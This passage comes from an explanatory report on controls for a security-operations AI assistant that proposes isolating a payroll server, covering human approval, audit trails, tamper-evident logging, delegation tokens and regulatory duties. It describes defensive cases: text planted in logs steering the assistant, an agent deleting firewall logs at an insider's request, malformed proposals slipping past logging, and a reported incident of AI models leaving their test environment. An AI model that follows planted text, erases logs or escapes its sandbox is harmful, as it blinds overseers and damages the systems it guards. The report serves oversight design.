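The same reasoning gives C / (C + N) as the threshold for isolation, which is 50% for the server. At p = 0.9, isolating PAY-DB-02 would therefore be much better than leaving it connected indefinitely. This supports letting the payroll managers authorise isolation in advance for cases where nobody answers several calls.

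### Making review better

A sandbox is a boundary that software can't reach beyond, so the software can work freely inside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in the company's own use. This evidence comes from a coding tool, and Anthropic doesn't report whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

In a SOC, narrow standard changes with limits can do the same job as a sandbox. In the laptop example, approval prompts may not be worth their $50 cost, and they may also make other reviews less valuable. Each percentage-point drop in q costs $200 per request in the server example. If a night of laptop approvals lowered a reviewer's q from 0.7 to 0.5, her next server decision would be worth $4,000 less.

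According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on wrong advice when they have to decide before they see it. For PAY-DB-02, the duty manager could look at the alert, the firewall entry and the change calendar, and say what she would do, before the approval page shows her the assistant's proposal. This takes longer but may be worth it. If the loss grows by $500 a minute, an extra minute costs about $430 on average, while raising q by five points is worth $1,000.

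*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of presenting an AI's advice. Twelve security analysts and 12 students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each presentation.

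| What the participants saw | Correct judgements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| A confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| A short written explanation | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would have changed the advice | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| A confidence bar, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

The written explanation was the quickest to read, but the less experienced participants trusted it too much. That is a reason not to build an approval page around a fluent paragraph from the model. The study was small, and because every group had AI advice, it can't show whether the advice helped. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

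At the university, screenshots of the original sources seem to have made checking easier. Analysts used the assistant on only three tickets in the first four weeks because they wanted to verify its text themselves. Banstola and colleagues then had the software attach an image of each page it consulted, and analysts used the assistant on 105 tickets over the next two months. Because the software attaches the images, the model can't invent them as it can invent a search result. However, the study measured how often analysts used the assistant, not how closely they looked at the screenshots. An accurate screenshot could also mislead them if the log entry it shows was forged.

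**Planted test cases.** If the SOC sends the duty manager two server requests a month and nine in ten are right, she will see a wrong one about every five months. That is too rare for her to learn from or for anyone to measure q. The SOC can add test requests, as Anthropic and Bono did in their experiments. For example, it could replay an old false alarm under the name of a decoy server, which the executor recognises and never isolates. After she decides, the page would show that the request was a test.

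The tests need to include requests that deserve approval, or a manager who refused everything would get a perfect score. Some tests should arrive at night, since a manager may decide better on a Tuesday morning than at 02:10. Tests also add prompts for managers to review, so a SOC should keep them rare and never send one during a real incident.

A small number of tests can give only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer stops wrong isolations. If she stops 14 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, which includes the 67% at which review becomes worthwhile for the server. Twenty tests could still be enough to identify a reviewer who approves almost everything, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

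## What the audit trail has to record

On Monday morning, the change team notices that somebody isolated PAY-DB-02 during the freeze. The team wants to know who caused the isolation, on what evidence, and with whose permission. The EDR product's log might contain this entry:

```
time:       2026-09-26 02:26:12
action:     Isolate
device:     PAY-DB-02
requestor:  soc-executor
comment:    Suspicious command shell
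status:     Succeeded
```

The entry is accurate, but a reader can't use it to answer any of the three questions. `soc-executor` is the credential of the small service that carries out isolations. The same name appears whether the analyst ordered the isolation, the assistant misread her question or an intruder stole the secret.

If the assistant works through the analyst's own account, the log names the analyst, who may not be the person responsible. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on identities for AI agents, warns that this undermines non-repudiation, meaning evidence that a person can't credibly deny. The analyst could blame the assistant for anything logged under her name, and nobody could prove otherwise. Misleading logs also help attackers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies from four other countries, describes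 an intruder who acts through a trusted agent. The log entries look legitimate, which delays detection.

The approver's name may be recorded in another system. In Elastic's sample workflow, it goes into a comment on the case. The isolation request has no case number, so an investigator has to match the two records by computer name and time, which is difficult if people isolated and released the same server several times in one night.

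### One identifier from the question to the command

In the payroll design, a request passes through six places before the server loses its connection. Each can log something that the others can't.

| Place | What it can log | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | The analyst's sign-in and her exact words | Which tools ran |
| Software around the model | Model version, standing instructions, retrieved text, the model's output | Whether the server was isolated |
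| MCP client, which connects the assistant to tools | The server, tool and parameters it called | What the tool did internally |
| MCP server of the proposal store | The call it received and the proposal it saved | What the analyst typed |
| Approval page and executor | The rules' verdict, the approver, the command sent | Why the model proposed it |
| EDR product | Credential, device, time and result | Everything before the command |

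Baez suggests using a session or trace identifier to join sign-ins, tool calls, policy decisions, approvals and results into one timeline. The software around the model creates the identifier when an analyst sends a message, and each later system copies it into its own log. The model must not choose the identifier, because planted text in its input could then make it attach a new proposal to a request that a duty manager had already approved.

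The identifier is most likely to get lost when the executor sends an isolation request to the EDR product, because the request has no field for it. With Microsoft's product, the executor can put the identifier in the comment. The executor should also save the action number the product returns, because anyone who can isolate a computer can type the same identifier in a comment.

The systems' clocks also have to agree. If the executor's clock is three minutes slow, its log shows an isolation at 02:23 that the duty manager approved at 02:26, and an approved action looks unauthorised. The NIST catalogue of security controls covers this in its audit and accountability (AU) family. AU-8 requires timestamps that systems can relate to a common time, and AU-12(1) requires the organisation to combine records from several systems into one trail and limit how far their times may differ.

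Baez also proposes measuring how many agent sessions a SOC can fully reconstruct. A small team could pick five isolations each month and have someone who wasn't on shift answer the change team's questions using only the records.

### A complete record for PAY-DB-02

Joined together, the records of the Saturday isolation might look like this. All the values are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

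```
{
  "trace_id":     "T-88213",
  "date":         "2026-09-26, all times UTC",
  "requester":    "soc-analyst-12",
  "agent":        "soc-assistant, instance 7",
  "model":        "example-model, version 2026-08-14",
  "instructions": "sha256 5b1e...",
  "prompt":       "sha256 90ac...",
  "evidence":     ["EDR alert 4471, sha256 c27d...",
                   "firewall log 02:07, sha256 18f4..."],
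  "explanation":  "sha256 e60b...",
  "proposed":     "isolate_host, device 7d31, Full",
  "rules":        "version 41, verdict ESCALATE",
  "consulted":    "payroll-oncall-02, job stopped 02:24",
  "approver":     "duty-manager-03, hardware key",
  "ticket":       "EC-1907, emergency change",
  "executed":     "isolate_host, device 7d31, Full",
  "edr_action":   "55120",
  "times":        {"asked":     "02:10:04",
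                   "proposed":  "02:12:31",
                   "approved":  "02:26:10",
                   "sent":      "02:26:12",
                   "confirmed": "02:26:49"},
  "result":       "isolated, confirmed by EDR product",
  "reversal":     "released 2026-09-27 15:30, duty-manager-01"
}
```

Each field is there because somebody may later dispute what happened.

| Field | A dispute it can settle |
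|---|---|
| Requester and agent | The analyst says the assistant acted without a request from anyone |
| Model version | The vendor says its current model doesn't make this mistake |
| Standing instructions | Somebody claims that the assistant had orders never to propose isolating a server |
| Prompt | The analyst says she only asked what the options were |
| Evidence | The EDR vendor has since reclassified alert 4471 as harmless, and the duty manager looks careless |
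| Proposed and executed parameters | She agreed to leave a few applications connected, but the server lost everything |
| Rules and verdict | The change team says the freeze rule should have required approval |
| Person consulted | The payroll team says nobody called |
| Approver | The duty manager says somebody else used her account |
| Ticket | The change team says nobody opened an emergency change |
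| Times | The payroll team says the connection dropped before the job stopped |
| EDR action number and result | The console shows two isolation orders, one of them still pending |
| Reversal | The server is back online, and nobody admits to releasing it |

The approver field shows only that someone signed in with the duty manager's key and approved the action. NIST warns in a blog post that reflexive approvals undermine the accountability that approval is meant to provide.

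The audit trail needs to include the model's actual output because investigators can't count on reproducing it later. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent may act differently even when the prompts appear identical, partly because the model's output varies at random. An investigator who reruns a prompt after an incident and gets a harmless answer has therefore learned little about what the model produced at the time.

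The hashes let an investigator check that a saved copy of the prompt or alert matches the original. They can't recreate the text, so the SOC has to keep the copy too. If a message is short and its hash is plain, anyone who suspects that the analyst typed "can you stop it?" can hash those words and compare the results. Including a secret key in the hash calculation prevents this.

NIST's basic list, AU-3, requires few of these fields. A record must establish what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and the identity of the people or entities involved. The six-line EDR entry arguably meets that requirement, since a service credential is an entity. An organisation that wants the other fields has to add them under AU-3(1), which lets it specify additional information to record.

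### Proposals that never ran

Suppose the duty manager declines to isolate PAY-DB-02 at 02:15, and four minutes later the assistant proposes disabling the account the database runs under. Either action would interrupt payroll. A reviewer can see this pattern only if the log includes the refusal. Baez proposes that monitoring software raise an agent's risk score when a successful privileged action follows a refusal. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends prioritizing review of high-risk cases in which a person denied an action.

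A recorded refusal can also protect the person who made it. If an intruder was on the server after all, the record shows what the duty manager knew when she left it connected. Without recorded refusals, the SOC can't estimate how often reviewers reject correct proposals.

Requests that expire can easily go missing from the record. In Elastic's sample workflow, the step that writes the decision to the case comes after the pause, so it would normally not run if nobody answers. The case would then have no record of the proposal to isolate the server, although the workflow's history would. For an expired request, the record should list each page and phone call, when it went out and whether it reached the phone.

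Addington's Agent-Lock logs every verdict, but its published algorithm has two logging gaps. It rejects proposals in the wrong format without logging them, so an agent under an attacker's influence could try many malformed proposals without leaving a trace in that log. It also logs an escalation when it pages someone, but doesn't log the person's answer. Both missing entries would be simple to add.

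### A token that names the person and the agent

The joined record depends on every place copying the identifier correctly. A stronger arrangement puts the names into the token that accompanies each request. OAuth, the common standard for giving programs limited access through tokens, already has a field for this, called `act`. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to use it. Simplified, a token for the payroll case would contain:

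```
{
  "client_id": "soc-assistant",
  "sub":       "soc-analyst-12",
  "act":       { "sub": "soc-assistant-instance-7" }
}
```

The `sub` claim identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and the `act` claim identifies the agent. `client_id` identifies only the registered application. Many systems infer the agent from it, but McGuinness points out that several agents may share one registration. If a SOC runs its triage assistant and its phishing assistant under the same registration, the log can't show which one sent a request.

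If a request names both the analyst and the assistant, the receiving system can check the two together. It could refuse an order to isolate PAY-DB-02 because this analyst has no access to payroll servers, even though the assistant does. That would prevent the confused-deputy problem. However, the proposal leaves the policy to each organisation, so a product could receive both names and still allow the request.

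The pair has no obvious place for the approver. When the executor isolates the server, the token could name the analyst, whose rights don't extend to it, or the duty manager, which would leave the analyst out of the request. McGuinness allows a nested chain of actors, but the chain lists the programs that passed the request along, so it doesn't include the duty manager. A SOC would therefore still need a separate approval record, linked by the trace identifier.

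The proposal is currently one person's draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards. It has no formal standing there and is listed as expiring on 1 November 2026. There are many other drafts on related subjects. According to the minutes of a June meeting of the IETF's OAuth group (IETF, 2026), a participant had asked Claude to collect drafts on agents and delegation and counted 32 from the previous six months. They were grouped into five categories, one of which was audit and compliance.

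Several of these drafts overlap. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) uses the same two fields in tokens that carry a request's context from service to service. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) adds signed receipts that record which system put each actor's name into the chain, which would help an investigator who doubts one of the names. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) describes how to apply existing protocols and defines no new ones. Its authors include employees of Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta.

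*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025), a draft that proposed a way for agents to act on a user's behalf, expired in February 2026. The OAuth group's proposed new charter, in the IETF's *WG Review*, includes authorising automated agents that work for users, so the group seems likely to pursue the subject, though not necessarily with any of these drafts.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a possible project and asked the public how to connect an agent's actions to a person's authorisation and how to log them so that nobody can alter the record. One of its three suggested use cases is agents that take or recommend security actions. The paper drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The project's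 page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (it now uses "SI", for Super Intelligence), has a summary of the comments but still lists the status as soliciting comments, and NIST has not yet settled the project's scope.

A SOC can't wait for this work to finish. It can give each assistant its own identity, as NIST's blog post recommends, and ask its EDR vendor whether the product accepts a token with both names and logs both. If the log keeps only one, the SOC has to store the other itself.

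### Making changes to the log visible

An intruder who gets PAY-DB-02 released may want to delete the record of the release, and an employee who approved a serious mistake has a motive to delete the record of the approval. AU-9 in the NIST catalogue requires organisations to protect logs from unauthorised access, changes and deletion. Its enhancements include write-once media, storage on a separate system, cryptographic protection and approval by two people for actions such as deleting logs.

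Write-once storage allows new entries but prevents existing ones from being changed or deleted until a set date. Some products let an administrator lift the lock, which weakens the protection against an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account. Write-once storage also preserves any false entries it receives.

A hash chain makes changes to the audit trail detectable on ordinary storage. The logging software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. The short hashes here are invented, and real hashes of this kind have 64 characters.

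| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:12, assistant proposes isolating PAY-DB-02 | 0000 | 4e1a |
| 2 | 02:26, duty manager approves | 4e1a | b730 |
| 3 | 02:26, executor isolates PAY-DB-02 | b730 | 19cf |

Suppose somebody changes entry 2 on Sunday so that it names a different approver. The new text gives a different hash, perhaps 8d52, but entry 3 still contains the original hash, b730. A program that checks the chain finds the mismatch and reports its location. The program can't restore the original text, so the SOC still needs a second copy.

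A more careful intruder would recalculate entry 3 as well, making the chain consistent again. Deleting entry 3 also leaves a valid chain of two entries. To catch either change, the software has to send the latest hash to a system the intruder doesn't control. If the software wrote 19cf into the change team's ticket at 02:27, anyone can compare it with the last hash in the chain on Monday.

The assistant shouldn't be able to change the log. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating agents so they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. Its guidance gives the example of an agent that installs updates and can write to most files. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both.

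Some entries, such as the retrieved text and the model's output, can come only from the assistant's side. The software around the model can send these to a collector that accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits. An intruder who controls the assistant's machine could still send false entries, so the SOC should compare the assistant's entries with what the MCP server, the executor and the EDR product recorded independently. If the EDR log contains an isolation that the assistant's log lacks, the assistant's log may be incomplete.

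The executor should write an entry before it sends the isolation request and another when the EDR product replies. If it crashes in between, the first entry shows that a request may have gone out. AU-5 in the NIST catalogue also requires the SOC to decide in advance what happens when the log store is down. If the executor refused to isolate a server during an outage, an attacker could block the response by attacking the log. Most SOCs would do better to save the entry on the executor's own disk, alert somebody and isolate the server.

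### What the model's explanation is evidence of

The log should keep the reason the assistant gives in its proposal, such as "the database service started a command shell", because it shows what the duty manager read. This text doesn't prove what caused the model to propose isolation. The model produces an explanation the way it produces any other text, as a likely continuation of its context, and the software doesn't check it against the computation that led to the tool call. If an investigator asks the model for an explanation after the outage, the answer is even weaker evidence, because the context then includes the outage and the investigator's question.

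Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, argue that existing audit mechanisms often capture isolated events, whereas auditing agents requires linking intent, delegation, authorisation and execution. Booth and colleagues similarly ask how agents could log their "actions and intent" verifiably. The SOC can confirm the action with the EDR product, and it has the analyst's typed words as evidence of her intent. A tamper-proof log of the model's stated intent proves only that the model wrote that statement at a given time.

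An investigator can test an explanation by rerunning the saved case with one piece of evidence removed. Suppose the model proposes isolation in 18 of 20 runs with alert 4471 and in 17 of 20 without it. The alert made little difference to the result, even if it was the stated reason. If the proposals disappear when the investigator removes a strange browser string from the web log, there is strong reason to suspect planted text. The test requires the same model version and the full text of everything the model read. It shows how the model tends to behave in such a case, but it doesn't directly show what happened on Saturday.

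### What full logging exposes

The full text needed for such tests is also sensitive. In the payroll case, it could include employees' names, salaries from a database error message and a password from a settings file. NIST's blog post lists logs among the places where people leave keys and tokens unprotected. Anyone who reads a valid token in the audit trail may be able to use it, so the software should remove credentials before writing an entry and record only which credential the program used.

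The trail would also show an attacker who read it which alerts led to action, who can approve an isolation at night and how long the duty manager takes to answer. A faithful record preserves planted instructions, so an assistant that can search the trail would read them again. Access should be narrow, and the assistant should see at most the short record, not the stored text.

An organisation may have to delete a person's data from write-once storage, which doesn't allow deletion. AU-3(3) in the NIST catalogue limits the personal information in audit records to what a privacy risk assessment has identified. One way to do this is to keep the short record and its hashes in the permanent log and put the full text in a separate store, encrypted with a different key for each incident. Destroying the key makes the text unreadable and leaves the hash chain intact. The SOC can then still show that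 the duty manager approved the isolation, but nobody can read the prompt or repeat the test. How long the organisation must keep the key depends partly on the legal duties covered in the next section.

Log volume also limits what a SOC can practically keep. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that long reasoning chains and large amounts of context make agents' logs very big, and that much of the text is repetitive or irrelevant to oversight. A SOC could save the full text only for sessions that lead to a proposal, and a shorter record for the rest. But if planted text led the assistant to report PAY-DB-02 as healthy, that session would produce no proposal, and the SOC would lose the evidence of the error. Keeping the full text of every session for a few weeks, and of sessions with proposals for longer, would reduce that loss at a moderate cost.

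## What regulators and insurers ask for

The type of company partly determines how long it must keep the record of the PAY-DB-02 isolation and whether someone had to approve the isolation beforehand. An EU bank has binding rules on both, while a furniture maker with its own SOC may have only its promises to customers, auditors and an insurer. Most of the binding rules cover changes, accounts and logs without mentioning AI, so they apply whether an analyst or an assistant started the isolation.

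### DORA, for financial firms in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), usually known as DORA, sets rules for how banks, insurers and other financial firms protect their IT, and has applied since January 2025. *Article 9, Protection And Prevention, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* allows a firm's network management to include automated mechanisms that isolate affected systems during a cyberattack. A bank therefore doesn't break DORA merely because software isolated a laptop before anyone had looked at the alert.

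The details are in technical standards that the European Union adopted under DORA, Delegated Regulation 2024/1774. Article 13 requires measures to isolate parts of the network and individual devices temporarily where necessary. Article 17 covers all changes to software, hardware, systems and security parameters. It doesn't mention host isolation, but isolating a server changes which network traffic the server accepts, and it would be hard to argue that this isn't a change to a system or its security parameters. For such a change, the firm's procedures have to include:

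- independence between the functions that approve changes and those that request and carry them out
- a record of the purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcome
- a way to abort the change or recover from it
- an assessment of how the change affects existing security measures
- safeguards for emergency changes, which the firm must document, reassess and approve afterwards.

The last item allows a bank to isolate a server first and approve the emergency change later. In the payroll example, the bank's own rule would require the duty manager's approval at 02:26 before the isolation, but DORA strictly would not. The article requires "adequate safeguards" for emergency changes but does not define them. A bank could easily defend a named approver and a call to the system's owner as safeguards, but a sentence in the assistant's standing instructions would be harder to defend because nothing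 enforces it.

The independence requirement may cause more trouble than the timing. If the duty manager also runs the SOC, the analyst's request and the approval both come from the same function. Similarly, SOC engineers who can edit the executor's rules could in effect approve their own changes. A bank could avoid both problems by placing the duty manager outside the SOC and giving the change team control of the rules.

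Under Article 12, the firm must log events related to access, changes, IT operations and network traffic. It must also protect the logs against tampering and deletion, detect failures of the logging system and synchronise its clocks with a documented, reliable source. The article sets no retention period, so each firm chooses its own based on its objectives, the reason for logging the event and its risk assessment.

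Article 21 requires firms to limit shared accounts and to make users identifiable for their actions at all times. An EDR log that names only `soc-executor` doesn't meet this requirement by itself, but the joined record, which also names the analyst and the duty manager, probably does.

Article 22 has a separate retention rule for evidence about incidents. As first published, it barred firms from keeping the evidence longer than necessary for its purpose, but set no minimum period. Regulation Tomorrow reports that a correction of 15 May 2025 amended this rule, so a compliance team should check the corrected text before setting a deletion date.

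Isolating a system by mistake can also count as an incident. Article 23 lists criteria that firms must consider when deciding whether to start their incident process, including unavailable systems and harm to the firm's transactions. If the assistant took a healthy payroll server offline, the bank might have to handle and document the outage as an incident even though no intruder was involved.

### The NIS2 rules for digital and security providers

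NIS2 is the EU's general cybersecurity directive. In October 2024 the EU adopted an implementing regulation with detailed requirements for certain digital businesses, such as cloud providers, data centres and managed security service providers. The regulation doesn't cover a manufacturer with its own SOC, but it would cover a company the manufacturer hires to monitor its systems at night.

The provider must apply change management to modifications and emergency changes, document them, and test and assess them beforehand as its risk assessment requires. If an emergency prevents it from following the procedure, it must record the result and explain why. The section on changes does not require anyone to approve a change. The closest requirement, in another section, is that providers separate conflicting duties where applicable.

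The logging rules are more specific. Where appropriate, logs must include everything that administrative accounts do, the output of security tools, and any time logging is started, stopped or paused. The provider must also log its incident response activities, which clearly include an isolation, and record evidence. It must back up the logs and keep them for a "predefined period" of its choosing.

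Under this regulation, an incident is significant if it makes a managed security service completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. An assistant could cause such an outage by mistakenly isolating a server on which the whole service depends. For a significant incident, NIS2 requires an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours.

### New York's cybersecurity regulation

New York's 23 NYCRR 500 applies to banks, insurers and other companies licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services. Unlike the two EU regulations, it gives retention periods in years. Section 500.6 requires two kinds of records, to the extent that the company's risk assessment calls for them:

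- Records that allow the company to reconstruct material financial transactions, kept for at least five years.
- Audit trails designed to detect and respond to cybersecurity events that could materially harm its normal operations, kept for at least three years.

The simplest policy is to keep every isolation record for three years. An intruder on a bank's payroll server could well cause material harm, so the record of isolating that server should be kept that long. The rule might not cover the record of a single isolated laptop, but nobody can tell when a laptop is isolated whether it is the start of a serious attack, and the short records take up little space.

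Each year the company must either certify that it complied with the regulation or acknowledge that it didn't, and it must keep the supporting documents for five years. This longer period also applies to its approval records if the company relies on them to show that it controls privileged access.

The regulation has no specific rule on who approves a change to a live system, and it doesn't mention AI. The department's October 2024 letter on cybersecurity risks from AI explained how the existing rules apply and added no new ones.

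### Is a SOC assistant high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These must have human oversight and automatic logs, and both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways, and neither seems to apply to an ordinary SOC assistant.

**Regulated products.** This category covers AI systems that are safety components of products such as machines or medical devices, or are such products themselves, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. A tool for questioning security alerts about a payroll server is neither a safety component nor a product of this kind.

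Annex III of the Act covers eight areas. The relevant one is critical infrastructure, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under Recital 55, safety components directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people's health and safety, and components intended solely for cybersecurity don't qualify.

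The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, which include *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), distinguish safety components from cybersecurity components and leave AI used only for cybersecurity outside the critical infrastructure category, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. Such a system could still be high-risk as part of a regulated product. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission also says that its examples aren't exhaustive and may change.

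The exemption is limited to AI used "solely" for cybersecurity, so it wouldn't cover a water company's assistant that isolates infected computers and also adjusts the pumps when pressure drops. Another of the eight areas is employment, which includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A SOC assistant that scores employees as possible insider threats might therefore be high-risk even if it never isolates anything.

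Adding a duty manager's approval doesn't change the classification. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft guidelines state that human involvement doesn't prevent a system from being high-risk, because classification depends on its intended purpose. The exemption also depends on purpose, so an assistant used only for cybersecurity seems to remain outside the high-risk category even if it can isolate a control computer at a waterworks without asking anyone. The Act's strictest rules would then not apply to that action, although it could endanger people and is one of the most dangerous a SOC assistant could take.

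A company whose assistant does qualify has more time than the original Act gave it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start of the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products, the rules start on 2 August 2028, the date that *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* gives in its discussion of machinery.

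### Audit standards

Many companies follow the SOC 2 audit standard because their customers insist on it. SOC here stands for "System and Organization Controls", not "security operations centre". A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls. Criterion CC8.1 requires the company to authorise, document, test and approve changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures. The guidance for this criterion also calls for a process for emergency changes.

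The company writes its own controls to meet this criterion, and the auditor checks whether the company followed them, typically over several months. If a control requires a person to approve every production change, each automatic laptop isolation is a failure of that control. The company can avoid this by writing that the change team approves certain containment actions in advance, within stated limits. The same isolation is then evidence that the control works.

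SOC 2 sets no retention period for logs, but the auditor may pick any isolation action from the audit period and ask for its ticket and approval. Records that the company deletes after 30 days would be gone by then.

ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, is just as general. Control 8.32 of the 2022 edition requires change management procedures, and control 8.15 requires the company to produce, store, protect and analyse logs. Other controls cover separation of duties and synchronised clocks. The company sets its own retention period for logs and must be able to justify it.

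PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard, is the most specific of the three. Requirement 6.5.1 calls for a reason for each production change, a description of its security impact, documented approval by authorised parties, testing, and a way to return to a secure state. Requirement 10 lists the details each log entry must contain, including the user, event type, time, outcome, origin and affected system. Companies must keep logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available.

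PCI DSS covers systems that handle card data and systems that could affect their security. A payroll database such as PAY-DB-02 normally isn't covered, but it could be if it shares an unsegmented network with the card systems. The standard also requires logs of everything that people with administrative access do, including any interactive use of an application's account. An analyst who types an order to an assistant that acts through its own credential is doing something similar. The standard was probably not written with this case in mind, so a company should agree on an interpretation with its assessor.

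These requirements in the three standards include no rule for AI agents that make changes. An auditor will probably treat the assistant's credential like any other service account and ask who is responsible for it and who reviews its access rights.

### Official advice on AI agents

Government cybersecurity agencies address AI agents directly, but their guidance isn't binding. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) advises organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It comes from six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including the Australian Signals Directorate.

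The sentence about low-risk tasks seems to describe where to start. Taken literally, it would rule out even a read-only assistant for PAY-DB-02, because its alerts and logs are sensitive. But the same guidance recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. This advice would be pointless if agents were never used for such actions. The guidance's conclusion also tells organisations to deploy agents incrementally, beginning with clearly defined low-risk tasks.

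The agencies say that the people who design or operate the system decide which actions need a person's approval, and that the agent must not make that decision. They also say that an agent shouldn't carry out a high-impact action without prior approval, and give system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples of where to require it.

Several of their other recommendations would fit the payroll design. They suggest separate "Reader" and "Actuator" roles with clear boundaries, similar to the split between the assistant and the executor. They also recommend issuing credentials only when a privileged action needs them. The executor would then have no permanent right to isolate PAY-DB-02, and a stolen credential would be much less useful to an attacker.

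The agencies want logs to record the tools an agent used and the information it retrieved, with tool results in a form people can read. They also want monitoring to cover prompts, decisions, actions and the agent's internal reasoning. They set no retention period but recommend storage-efficient methods to keep log volume manageable.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* is more open to fast action. It describes how AI could run several response playbooks at once "at machine speed" while people keep oversight of high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, the AI would propose containment for a person to review. The agency also tells organisations to align AI tools with change management and to test how their defence continues when the AI fails.

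Read literally, its rule requiring human approval for state-changing actions is hard to reconcile with its allowance for preapproved, reversible ones. Isolating a laptop changes its state, so the rule would require a person to approve each isolation, while the allowance would let the software act alone. The two are consistent if approving a type of action in advance, as with a standard change, counts as human approval.

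In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a shorter note after OpenAI models left their test environment during an evaluation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The note still describes agentic AI as a potential "force multiplier" for defenders. It advises organisations to start with lower-risk uses, set clear approval points for higher-risk activities, log actions and outcomes, and keep a way to stop the agent and undo its actions.

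This advice applies only partly to automatic containment. The six agencies wrote mainly about agents built on large language models, so the advice largely doesn't cover a fixed detection rule that isolates a laptop. It is less clear whether it covers Microsoft's attack disruption, which uses small language models among other models and takes disruptive actions without approval. A company that follows the advice should limit such a feature to actions it has approved in advance and can reverse, and should check whether those actions include disabling accounts that servers depend on.

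The agencies also tell organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. This advice helps when waiting for approval takes up only an analyst's time. It helps less when an intruder may reach a second machine during the wait, because an organisation could then defend either isolating the first machine at once or asking first as a way to contain risk.

### The requirements side by side

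| Source | Who must approve | What to log | How long | Does it name AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA and its standards | An independent function, afterwards in an emergency | Changes, access, operations | The firm decides | Not in the rules on changes and logs |
| NIS2 implementing regulation | Nobody, in the section on changes | Administrators' activity, incident response | The provider decides | Not in the rules on changes and logs |
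| 23 NYCRR 500 | No specific rule for changes | Serious security events, material transactions | 3 years, 5 years | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | Human oversight, usually without approval of each action | Events during the system's operation | At least 6 months | Yes |
| SOC 2 | Whoever the company's own controls name | Evidence that the controls worked | No figure | No specific rule |
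| ISO 27001 | Whoever the company's procedures name | Activities, exceptions, faults | The company decides | No specific rule |
| PCI DSS | Authorised parties | Administrators' actions, with listed details | 12 months | No specific rule |
| Six-agency guidance | A person, before high-impact actions | Tools, retrieved data, decisions, actions | No figure | Yes |
| Australian note, July 2026 | Approval points for higher-risk activities | Actions and outcomes | No figure | Yes |

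No single row of the table gives a SOC a complete answer. The official advice covers the SOC's AI assistant most directly but sets no retention period. New York's regulation, which has no rule for AI agents, sets the longest retention periods.

### Insurance

A cyber insurer could require human approval as a condition of cover, ask about AI agents on the application form, demand logs after a loss, or exclude autonomous actions. Vendors and anonymous websites sometimes present such terms as standard. These claims are unconfirmed without a policy form or a statement from a named insurer, so a buyer who hears one should ask to see the wording.

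*When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests that insurers haven't settled how to treat losses caused by AI agents. It says they may revise definitions, add endorsements, change prices or introduce targeted exclusions, but it cites no policy that already requires human approval or excludes an agent's actions. Insurers also have little claims data on losses caused by autonomous systems. Morgan Lewis advises companies to preserve logs of an agent's instructions, permissions, decisions and human approvals. This is legal advice on preparing for a dispute, and it is sensible whether or not insurers ask for the logs.

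Insurance may not cover an outage caused by an AI assistant that isolates the wrong server. Morgan Lewis explains that cover often depends on terms such as "security failure" or "unauthorized access", and that the wording varies from policy to policy. These terms fit an intruder who breaks in, but the assistant has a valid credential and the company's permission to isolate servers, so nobody has gained unauthorized access.

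The cause of the isolation therefore matters a great deal. The table shows how the usual policy terms apply to four versions of the payroll case, but a particular policy could lead to different answers.

| What happened | Unauthorised access? | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
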